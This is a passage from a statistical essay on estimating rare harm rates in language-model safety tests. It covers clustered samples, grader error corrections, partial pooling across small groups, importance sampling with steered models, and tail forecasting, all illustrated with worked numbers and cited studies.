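V is the variance of xᵢ between prompts. W is the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), the variance between responses to the same prompt. If the developer runs n prompts K times each, the estimated rate has variance

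(V + W/K)/n

Collecting more responses per prompt reduces only W. Two responses to the same prompt are related only through xᵢ, so their covariance is V and their correlation ρ is V/(p(1 − p)). The same formulas apply when users replace prompts and their messages replace responses.

The table gives the effective sample size of three plans.

| Correlation within a prompt | 300 prompts, once each | 30 prompts, ten times each | 300 prompts, ten times each |
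|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 158 | 1,579 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 55 | 545 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 33 | 330 |

At a harm rate of 1%, 300 prompts answered once give a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. The same number of responses from 30 prompts answered ten times each gives a standard error of 1.35 points if responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. New prompts are therefore better than repeats when they cost the same. Repeats can still be worthwhile if the developer has run out of prompts, since at that correlation ten responses to each of 300 prompts give the same precision as 545 independent responses.

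Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its responses are, would make repeated responses agree more. Miller advises against this because it changes the behavior under test and can move variance from W to V. A lower temperature could also hide harm, since a prompt that draws a harmful response 2% of the time at the normal setting may never draw one at temperature zero.

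The data show how much clustering matters through the total for each prompt. Miller's clustered standard error is, in essence,

(1/N)·√(Σ (total for the prompt − expected total)²)

where N is the number of responses and the expected total is the overall rate times the number of responses to that prompt. Suppose 3 of 300 responses are harmful, from 30 prompts with ten responses each. The clustered standard error is 0.55 points if three different prompts produced them and 0.98 if one prompt produced all three.

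When a developer compares two models on the same prompts, the variation between prompts partly cancels, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If V is half the variance for both models and their values of xᵢ have a correlation of 0.8, pairing the responses by prompt lowers the variance of the difference by 40%. *Who Gets Named* points out that applying the design effect to such a comparison would widen an interval that should narrow.

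### Bounds when there are few clusters

For rare harm, the effective sample size is only a rough guide, because it describes the variance and not the probability of finding nothing. The beta-binomial model gives that probability directly. It assumes that each cluster has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and that cases within a cluster are independent given that rate. The probability of k harmful cases among m is then

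P(K = k) = C(m, k)·B(k + a, m − k + b)/B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

With a true rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, all 300 prompts from the 12 templates get harmless responses 23% of the time, compared with 4.9% for independent prompts. The 95% upper bound after such a result depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Beta-binomial upper bound | Exact bound at the effective size |
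|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 6.5% | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% | 22% |

The beta shape is an assumption. For a given rate and correlation, the worst case is that some templates have a harm rate of zero and the rest all share the same harm rate. At a correlation of 0.1, that would raise the upper bound from 2.0% to 2.9%. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model over putting the effective size into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent cases. In this example, the exact formula overstates the upper bound, which is the safer error.

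A sample without harmful cases contains no information about ρ, so the developer has to take it from other tests or report the bound for several values. The bound in the last row doesn't require a value for ρ. If 12 independent templates produce no harm, at most 22% of templates would produce any in 25 prompts, and the rate per response is also at most 22%.

When the sample does contain harmful cases, a common method is the cluster bootstrap, which redraws whole clusters with replacement and recomputes the rate each time. A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the cases within each chosen cluster. The developer can instead multiply the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², to allow for the small number of clusters, and use the result in a Wilson interval. Here t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. For 12 templates,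 t is 2.20, which lowers the effective size from 88 to 70.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* tested these methods on simulated people who each wrote about 30 texts, with a true rate of 90% and a correlation near 0.1. An interval that ignored the clustering by person contained the true rate about 65% of the time. With 20 people, coverage was 91.7% for a cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for both a hierarchical bootstrap and an adjusted interval closely related to Wilson's. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

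With fewer than about 50 clusters, the adjusted interval is better than the cluster bootstrap for fairly common outcomes. For harm rates near 1%, the simulations provide little guidance, and a bootstrap fails when the sample has no harmful cases to redraw. A beta-binomial bound computed for several values of ρ is safer at those rates.

### Four prompts out of 328

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how repeated responses can make a result ambiguous. As Kaur recounts, the test had 328 held-out prompts, and the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of them. That is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful.

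A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive responses. If each of the four prompts had at least one harmful response among its five, the total number of harmful responses is between 4 and 20, and the rate is between 0.24% and 1.22%. The published numbers are not enough to narrow that range. The card reports that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, so responses to the same prompt were clearly related.

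The rate per prompt also depends on how many responses the testers sample. If every response had an independent 0.25% chance of being harmful, testers would flag 1.2% of prompts by sampling five responses per prompt and 12% by sampling fifty. If instead four prompts always drew harmful responses and the others never did, testers would flag 1.2% of prompts regardless of how many responses they sampled.

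The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes its harmful-request results in words. In tests of a single harmful message, Mythos 5.1 responded badly "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". Whether chance could explain such a difference depends on the number of responses, the number of prompts, and how closely repeated responses to the same prompt agree.

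### How grading errors swamp a rare harm

Large tests usually need a model to grade them. For example, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude that another AI model reviewed for eight kinds of misleading behavior. If such a reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of honest sessions for one kind, it would produce about 41 false flags for that kind alone.

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and the true harm rate is 0.1%. In 100,000 responses, 100 are harmful and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flags are correct, and the reported harm rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate.

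A larger sample makes this worse, because the interval estimates how often the grader flags a response and narrows around that rate, 1.1%, rather than the true harm rate of 0.1%. With 300 responses, the exact 95% interval contains the true rate about 36% of the time. With 10,000 responses, it typically runs from 0.9% to 1.3%, and with a million, from 1.07% to 1.11%.

### Correcting for known error rates

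Let r be the grader's recall, the share of harmful responses it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of safe responses it flags. The flagged rate q is then

q = rp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(r − f)

Epidemiologists have known this as the Rogan–Gladen correction since 1978 and use it for imperfect diagnostic tests. In the example, it gives (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. The estimate is negative when the grader happens to flag a smaller share of responses than its false-positive rate, and analysts then report zero.

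The developer has to estimate r and f by having people grade some of the same responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry the uncertainty of those estimates through the correction. With n machine grades, and human grades that identify n_safe safe responses and n_harm harmful ones, the corrected rate has a variance of about

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n_safe + p²·r(1 − r)/n_harm]/(r − f)²

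With 100,000 machine grades, 1,000 safe responses and 100 harmful ones, the standard error is 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the harm rate. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate accounts for 99% of the variance, so grading more responses by machine would barely reduce the standard error.

Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, followed by more human grades for whichever kind of response contributes more uncertainty. In this example, their formula gives about 330 safe responses for each harmful one. Even with this allocation, people would have to grade about 190,000 safe responses to get the corrected rate to within 0.05 points. Without any machine grader, they could estimate the rate that precisely from about 15,000 responses, so the correction increases the human grading needed when the false-positive rate is ten times the harm rate.

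Clustering and grading errors often occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which had GPT-5.4 judge whether pairs of comments from different peer reviews were similar, combines the two corrections in one bootstrap. For harm rates, the steps would be:

1. Redraw whole prompts or users with replacement and recompute the flagged rate.
2. Redraw the recall and the false-positive rate from binomial distributions based on the human-graded sample.
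3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen formula.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In that study, the grader was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Three errors in 94 are consistent with a false-positive rate between about 0.7% and 9%. That range is tolerable when the outcome is common but too wide to be useful for a harm rate of 0.1%. If the human-graded sample had contained no false positives, the bootstrap would have treated the false-positive rate as exactly zero.

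If a grader flags none of 300 responses, the 95% upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.99%. The flagged rate is at least the grader's recall r times the harm rate p, so the harm rate is at most 0.99%/r. That is 1.1% for a recall of 90% but 5.0% for a recall of 20%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a grader that caught roughly a fifth of the known patterns of failure and reported none in one batch. It concludes that a reported rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate without independent human data. If people measured the grader's recall on similar conversations, that would supply a limit, though a weak one.

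### Second opinions from machines and people

Running the grader again does little to remove its errors, because it tends to repeat them. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models each judge ten times whether each of 250 answers matched a reference answer. On the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between grades of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design effect, ten grades were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

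Some methods estimate a grader's error rates from repeated grades alone, with no human labels, by assuming that the repeats are independent given the truth. Zhang and Martinez tested one such method in 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for how often the grader accepted a wrong answer never contained the value calculated from human labels. A beta-binomial version, which allows for correlation between repeats, raised coverage to 90% on the balanced data.

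Human graders disagree too. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a model's response in a mental health conversation was desirable. If two clinicians each err independently with probability e, they agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e), so those figures correspond to error rates of about 13% to 18%. The clinicians were judging serious situations, and agreement on ordinary messages is probably higher. But if the true harm rate is 0.1%, even a 1% error rate would lead graders to wrongly flag about ten harmless responses for every harmful one.

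Lee and colleagues treat human judgments as the truth, assuming that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. A developer who takes this approach should choose the procedure before grading begins. Counting a response as harmful when any one of three clinicians objects will give a higher rate than requiring two to object, and the corrected rate will reflect whichever definition the developer chose.

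### Error rates that differ between groups

A grader may make different mistakes in different dialects or languages. For example, it could mistake slang for a threat, or miss dangerous advice in a language it handles poorly. The table shows hypothetical results for three languages.

| Language | True harm rate | Grader catches | Grader wrongly flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 1.09% |
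| B | 0.1% | 90% | 3% | 3.09% |
| C | 2% | 30% | 0.5% | 1.09% |

Speakers of B appear to encounter harm almost three times as often as speakers of A, although the true rates are the same. Speakers of C encounter harm 20 times as often as speakers of A, but the reported rates for A and C are equal.

Correcting all three languages with the error rates for A increases the false difference from threefold to more than twentyfold. The corrected rates are 2.3% for B and 0.1% for C.

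Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. For the same grader, r − f, which measures how well it separates correct from incorrect answers, was 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on one model's answers produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by r − f, so a small mismatch in error rates between groups has a large effect when the grader is poor.

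The developer therefore needs human grades from each group. Checking that two groups have the same false-positive rate is as hard as comparing their harm rates. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in one language and 1% in another. By the earlier calculation, the developer would need about 2,300 human-graded safe responses in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fiedler also warns that finding no significant difference does not prove that the error rates are equal.

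### Combining machine and human grades

Prediction-powered inference uses a few human grades to correct many machine ones, without estimating the grader's error rates. People grade a random sample of the responses, and the machine grades all of them. The estimate is

p̂ = human rate in the sample + λ·(machine rate elsewhere − machine rate in the sample)

If the sample contains more machine flags than usual, it probably also contains more harm than usual, so the second term lowers the estimate. That term averages zero because the sample is random. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased grader, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as one based on the human grades alone.

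*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the method's variance. With unlimited machine grades and the best λ, it equals the variance of the estimate from human grades alone times one minus the squared correlation between human and machine grades. For rare harm, that squared correlation is close to the machine grader's recall times the share of its flags that are right. The last column of the table gives the gain for a grader that catches 90% of harmful responses.

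| True harm rate | Grader wrongly flags | Share of flags that are right | Each human grade is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 5.0 |
| 1% | 1% | 48% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 1.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 47% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 90% | 5.3 |

The method saves most of the human work when harm is common, but much less when it is rare. At a harm rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it makes 10,000 human grades only about as informative as 10,800. The choice of λ also matters more when harm is rare. The original version of the method sets λ to 1, which in this case makes the variance ten times as large as it would be with human grades alone. The best value is about 0.08, but a developer who has seen only a handful of harmful responses cannot estimate it well. The usual confidence intervals also rely on a normal approximation, which fails when the human sample contains few or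 no harmful responses.

Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human-graded responses differ from the rest, for instance because they came from an older test. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still valid then, provided the grader's error rates depend only on whether a response is harmful. That condition is doubtful for small groups, as the three languages show, so it seems better to draw a new random sample from the group and use prediction-powered inference.

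People can also check the machine's flags, as with a screening classifier. Suppose they review all 1,089 flags in the 100,000 responses, confirm 90 as harmful, and find nothing harmful among 3,000 unflagged responses chosen at random. The 95% lower and upper bounds on the harm rate are 0.075% and 0.23%. If they had instead graded 4,089 responses chosen at random and found four harmful ones, the bounds would be 0.033% and 0.22%. Checking the flags gives much firmer evidence that harm occurs, but the upper bound stays about the same because it depends on how many unflagged responses people have read.

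## Estimating a rate when no more cases can be had

Sometimes a developer has graded every case it can get from a group and still has only 300. It then needs other information to narrow the interval. It can use data from other groups, which assumes that this group resembles them, or study the prompts it already has more closely, which assumes that they represent the group's other prompts.

### Partial pooling

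Suppose a grader marks 9 of a group's 300 responses harmful, an observed rate of 3%, while the average rate across many groups is 1%. The excess could be a real difference, luck, or some of each. Partial pooling averages the group's own rate with the general one:

estimate = (k + κm)/(n + κ)

Here k is the number of harmful cases among the group's n cases, m is the average rate across groups, and κ is the number of cases the average rate is weighted as. If m is 1% and κ is 500, the average rate counts as 5 harmful cases in 500. Adding the group's 9 in 300 gives 14 in 800, so the estimate falls from 3% to 1.75%. *DIAG* (2026) uses the same formula to score mathematics topics with few questions.

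The formula comes from the beta-binomial model, applied to groups instead of clusters of prompts. The distribution of the groups' true rates is called the prior. A prior worth 500 cases at 1% is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 495. Its standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points, and 95% of groups have true rates between 0.33% and 2.0%. Combining the prior with the group's data gives the posterior, a beta distribution for the group's rate with parameters 14 and 786. The middle 95% of the posterior, called the credible interval, runs from 0.96% to 2.77%, while the exact interval from the group's own cases runs from 1.4% to 5.6%.

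The developer can estimate κ from how much the groups differ. If τ is the standard deviation of their true rates, then κ = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1. Suppose many groups have 300 cases each and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 0.73 points. Sampling alone would produce about 0.57, and subtracting the variances leaves a τ of about 0.44. With only 20 groups, the difference between the variances is very noisy and can easily come out at zero, in which case the method would give every group the same rate.

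If the groups do follow this prior, pooling lowers the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.57 points to 0.35. But that is an average over groups, and the result for one group depends on its true rate:

| True rate | Typical error of the group's own rate, in points | Typical error after pooling, in points | Average pooled estimate | 95% credible interval contains the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
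| 0.5% | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.81% | 93% |
| 1% | 0.57 | 0.22 | 1.00% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1.38% | 72% |
| 3% | 0.98 | 1.30 | 1.75% | 29% |
| 5% | 1.26 | 2.54 | 2.50% | 2% |

Pooling improves the estimates for groups with true rates between about 0.4% and 2.3% and worsens the rest. A group with a true rate of 5% is estimated at 2.5% on average, and its interval almost never contains the true rate. Under the prior, fewer than one group in a thousand has a rate above 3%, so these failures barely affect the average, even though high-rate groups matter most in a safety test.

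Pooling can also make a group look safer than its own data support. Suppose the general rate is 0.1%, again given the weight of 500 cases, and a group has no harmful cases in 300. The pooled 95% upper bound is 0.24%, compared with 0.99% from the exact method. The same prior would give an upper bound of 0.38% with no data from the group at all. Most of the apparent evidence of safety therefore comes from the assumption that the group is like the others.

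### Earlier methods from medical prediction

Statisticians have used shrinkage of this kind for decades. Two methods for auditing prediction models in small groups predate most of its use on language models. In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that give every patient a risk score. They fitted one statistical model to all groups' scores together, with terms for the true outcome and for attributes such as age, sex and race. They then simulated scores for each group from the fitted model and used them to compute the group's error rates.

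In one test, Miller and colleagues used records of 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. They treated the rates in the full data as the truth and applied the method to samples of 5,000 patients. The estimates improved most for the smallest groups, though the intervals contained the true rate slightly less often than they should have. In simulations where attributes interacted, a model without interactions did much worse than the plain estimates. They therefore compare the model's fit on held-out data with that of a smooth curve drawn through the group's own scores. If the curve fits better, they advise revising the model or going back to the plain estimate.

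A grader that outputs a harm score instead of a yes or no would allow the same approach for harm rates. But rare harm lies in the tail of the scores, where the assumed shape of the distribution matters most. If scores follow a normal distribution, 0.1% of them lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.5% if they follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance. It is hard to tell these two distributions apart with only a few hundred scores.

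Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, dropped the need for scores and modeled the rates directly. The method suits groups formed by crossing attributes. A teenager writing in Spanish, for example, would get a baseline rate plus an effect for teenagers, an effect for Spanish and an effect for that exact combination. The method chooses the effects θ that minimize

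Σ (fitted rate − observed rate)²/σ² + λ Σ|θ|

The first sum runs over groups, where σ² is the sampling variance of each group's rate, so larger groups count more. The second sum penalizes every effect. With λ = 0 the fitted rates equal the observed ones, and with a very large λ every group gets the same rate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by testing predictions on held-out parts of the data. They also estimate a common variance per case from all groups, because otherwise a group with no harmful cases would have zero variance and therefore infinite weight.

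They tested the method on the same hospital data, drawing samples of 5,000 admissions from 73,988. They grouped admissions by race, age and gender into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 cases in the sample. Structured regression was much more accurate than the plain estimates, especially for small groups. Two older shrinkage methods improved accuracy by about as much, which suggests that most of the gain comes from shrinkage itself. Averaged over groups, the method's intervals had close to nominal coverage and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. The intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still, but their coverage was well below nominal.

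The method penalizes an effect specific to Spanish-speaking teenagers more heavily than one shared by all teenagers or all Spanish speakers. If there are few cases from Spanish-speaking teenagers, the method will shrink the effect specific to them toward zero.

### The Dirichlet–multinomial estimator

The Bayesian method that Ferrara and colleagues use for small groups looks similar but by default borrows no information. It sorts people into four cells by whether they belong to the group and whether the decision was favorable. The prior for the share of people in each cell is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to several categories. Adding the observed counts to its parameters gives the posterior. The method then draws many sets of shares from the posterior, computes the gap between the group's rate and everyone else's for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the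 gaps as the interval. It reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

The default prior adds one imaginary person to each cell, so the group's own rate is estimated with two extra cases, one harmful and one harmless. With no harmful cases in 300, the 95% upper bound is 0.99%, the same as the exact bound to two decimals. The two-sided interval runs from 0.008% to 1.2%. Its lower end is always above zero, so it excludes the true rate of a perfectly safe group. The method handles small counts without a normal approximation, but it can make an estimate more precise only if the developer replaces the flat prior with real information, such as historical results.

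### Hierarchical models for language-model tests

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) uses pooling to estimate language models' accuracy on individual topics. A regression predicts each topic's accuracy from features such as the text of its questions and the model's confidence. The final estimate averages this prediction with the topic's observed accuracy, which gets a weight of A/(A + σ²), where σ² is the observed accuracy's sampling variance and A measures how far the true accuracies lie from the predictions.

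On multiple-choice tests, pooling reduced the mean squared error by an average of 30% compared with using each topic's own accuracy, and the intervals were 20% narrower. Most intervals had at least 90% coverage, against a nominal 95%. The gain was smaller with more data. When every topic had 50 questions, the median reduction in mean squared error was 14%. On one set of text-generation tasks, pooling increased the error by 60% over the plain estimate.

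Correct answers are common and harm is rare, so the method transfers poorly from accuracy to harm rates. If a group has no harmful cases, the usual estimate of σ² is zero. All the weight then goes to the group's own rate of 0%, so the method borrows nothing from other groups when the group's own data are least informative. Beta-binomial models avoid this problem, and several evaluation papers from 2025 use them. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives each domain its own prior, so a small subdomain borrows only from others in the same domain. For harm rates, the estimate for messages about self-harm might then borrow from other mental health topics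 but not from programming.

More complex tests need models with several layers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a general framework for expensive evaluations with nested parts. *DEPART* (2026) models every combination of language model, benchmark and language, many of which have only one trial. It separates the variation due to language from the variation due to its interaction with a particular model or benchmark. This could show whether speakers of one language fare badly everywhere or only with one system.

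Data on the same group from an earlier version of the system may also help. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) presents a Bayesian framework for scoring language models that allows evaluators to reuse earlier evidence where they can justify it. Here they must assume that the update did not change the group's rate much, instead of assuming that groups resemble each other. If the test is meant to find out whether the update did harm, this assumption presupposes much of the answer.

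### Why pooled intervals give no guarantee for one group

An exact or concentration bound holds with the stated probability whatever the group's true rate is, whereas a credible interval holds with that probability on average over rates drawn from the prior. Fogliato and colleagues construct intervals that do not require the normal model for the true accuracies, but the 95% coverage is still an average over groups. If 95 of 100 intervals contain the true value, the five that miss it could belong to the five worst-off groups. Fogliato and colleagues warn that people who use these intervals to test hypotheses about individual groups may draw unsupported conclusions.

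*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) shows the drawback of shrinkage by simulating drug trials in which one group of patients gets no benefit from the drug. The table compares estimates from that group's own data with estimates under three strengths of shrinkage. A negative bias makes the drug look effective in that group.

| Method | Bias in the no-benefit group | Coverage in that group | Correctly picks it as the worst | Coverage for whichever group looks worst |
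|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's own data | 0.00 | 95% | 51% | 81% |
| Weak shrinkage | −0.09 | 93% | 63% | 91% |
| Medium shrinkage | −0.14 | 89% | 65% | 92% |
| Strong shrinkage | −0.22 | 82% | 67% | 93% |

Every amount of shrinkage made the estimate worse for the no-benefit group, but shrinkage helped for whichever group looked worst, because a group that looks worst among many usually does so partly through bad luck. A developer who cared about teenagers before the test should therefore rely on the teenagers' own data. A developer who scans 100 groups for the highest rate will do better with pooled estimates, and will also pick the right group more often.

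The developer can test a pooling model on groups whose rates it already knows well:

1. Choose groups with many cases, such as 30,000 each. At a rate of 1%, the standard error is then a tenth of what 300 cases give.
2. Cut one of them down to 300 cases at random and leave the others as they are.
3. Fit the pooling model, and record the shortened group's estimate and interval.
4. Compare them with the rate in the group's full data.
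5. Repeat with many random cuts of every large group, and list the errors and coverage for each group separately.

Fogliato and colleagues ran this type of check with 1,000 rounds of sampling, but their main results average over groups. That average can hide failures in the large groups with the highest harm rates, so a developer should look at those groups first.

Passing the check is limited evidence, because thousands of random cuts of 20 large groups still test only 20 groups. Even if the intervals worked for all 20, under the exact bound they could still fail for up to 14% of such groups. Tests on large groups also can't rule out that the small group is unlike them, for instance because few people write in its language and the model had little training data in it.

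### Importance sampling

The developer can also learn more about how the system responds to the group's own prompts, instead of borrowing from other groups. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single response can miss. They put 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% drew at least one harmful response when they sampled 10,000 responses to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

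Grading errors could account for part of that increase, because a grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe responses would flag 63% of the requests at least once.

Sampling thousands of responses to every prompt is expensive. Importance sampling draws them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y to the prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the unsafe version does. For k responses from the unsafe version, the estimated probability of harm is

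x̂ = (1/k) Σ h(yᵢ)·P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. The average of one term over the unsafe version's responses is Σ Q(y)·h(y)·P(y)/Q(y). Q cancels and leaves Σ h(y)P(y), the original model's probability of harm, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version half the time. In 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. If each has a weight of 0.0002, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

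Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by steering. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference to its activations as it generates text. To keep Q close to P, they mix the steered model's word probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few words. They choose the settings that should give the least variable estimates. This requires access to the model's weights, so most outside auditors can't do it.

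They report that the method needs about 5% of the samples that plain sampling does. The reduction would be far larger if the weights were equal. In the example, 500 equally weighted harmful and safe draws would match about five million plain ones. Real weights vary enormously because the steered model makes some harmful responses much more likely and others only slightly more likely.

This variation can also make an estimate look better than it is. Suppose half of the original model's harm is of a kind that appears in only one in 10,000 of the unsafe version's responses. About 95% of runs with 500 responses will contain no harm of this kind, and their estimates will be half the true rate. In most of the other runs it will appear once, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate will be about ten times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a typical run gives one that is too low and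 contains no sign of the problem.

The published comparison cannot show how common such failures are at very low rates. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 plain samples per prompt, and left out prompts for which those samples contained no harm. A prompt with a harm rate of one in 100,000 would be left out 90% of the time. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low to check with any feasible number of plain samples.

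*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a rare event as a chain of moderately likely steps. For example, five steps of 10% each give a probability of 0.001%.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Importance sampling gives a probability of harm for each prompt tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the upper tails of many distributions have a similar shape. If x is a prompt's probability of harm, Jones and colleagues define its score as

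ψ = −ln(−ln x)

and assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/N and solving gives the score they expect from the worst of N prompts:

ψ = −(ln N + b)/a

If one prompt in N has a probability of harm of at least x, then in practice −ln x falls by a constant factor each time N grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 10 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 100 has at least one in 10,000. Then −ln x falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 6.1, or a probability of 0.2% for the worst prompt in 1,000. Dividing once more gives 4.1, or 1.7% for the worst in 10,000.

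Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

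These results are good enough to warn that a failure is likely, but not to certify a rate. The line depends on ten prompts, and the method gives no interval. Most of the tests also used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can compute directly, instead of the probability of any harmful response. In a smaller test with sampled responses, 75% of the forecasts were right about when the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

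The forecast also concerns only the group's single worst prompt, while the harm rate is an average over all its prompts. A group in which one prompt in 10,000 always draws harm could still have a harm rate near 0.01%.

### Lower bounds and waiting times

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* gives a lower bound on the probability of harm that needs no confidence level. The method treats a model's possible responses to one prompt as a tree that branches at every word. The probability of a branch is the product of the word probabilities along it, which the model supplies. The search follows branches that resemble harmful text and adds up the probabilities of those the grader marks harmful. The true probability of harm is at least that sum, even if the search is poor, because any missed branches could only add to it. This assumes that the grader is right and that a response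 with a harmful beginning stays harmful however it continues.

The lower bounds are valid but very low. For one request to Llama 3.2 3B, a search that generated 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) proved that the probability of harm was at least about 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens found no harm and gave an exact upper limit of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. A positive lower bound proves that harm is possible and gives developers examples to fix, but it can't show that a prompt is safe.

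*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how many responses a prompt can draw before one is unsafe. Many prompts have drawn no unsafe response when the sampling budget runs out, so the paper borrows from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It then sets the bound using conformal prediction, a way to calibrate predictions on data with known outcomes.

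Such a bound is easy to convert into a harm rate for a single prompt. If the chance of getting through 1,000 responses without harm is 90%, the probability of harm per response is about 0.01%. But a conformal guarantee generally averages over new prompts drawn in the same way as the calibration prompts, so a developer who calibrates on all traffic can't assume that the stated coverage holds for teenagers' messages.

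### What stays unknown about the group's other prompts

These methods estimate the probability of harm more precisely for the prompts tested. They remove the variation between responses to the same prompt but not the variation between prompts. With 300 prompts, a harm rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same prompt, knowing every prompt's probability of harm exactly would lower the standard error only from 0.57 to 0.41 percentage points.

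Importance sampling may not lower the upper bound at all. Suppose it shows that all 300 tested prompts have almost no chance of drawing a harmful response. About 1% of the group's other prompts could still always draw harm, so the 95% upper bound on the group's rate stays at 0.99% unless the developer assumes that no prompt can be much worse than those tested.

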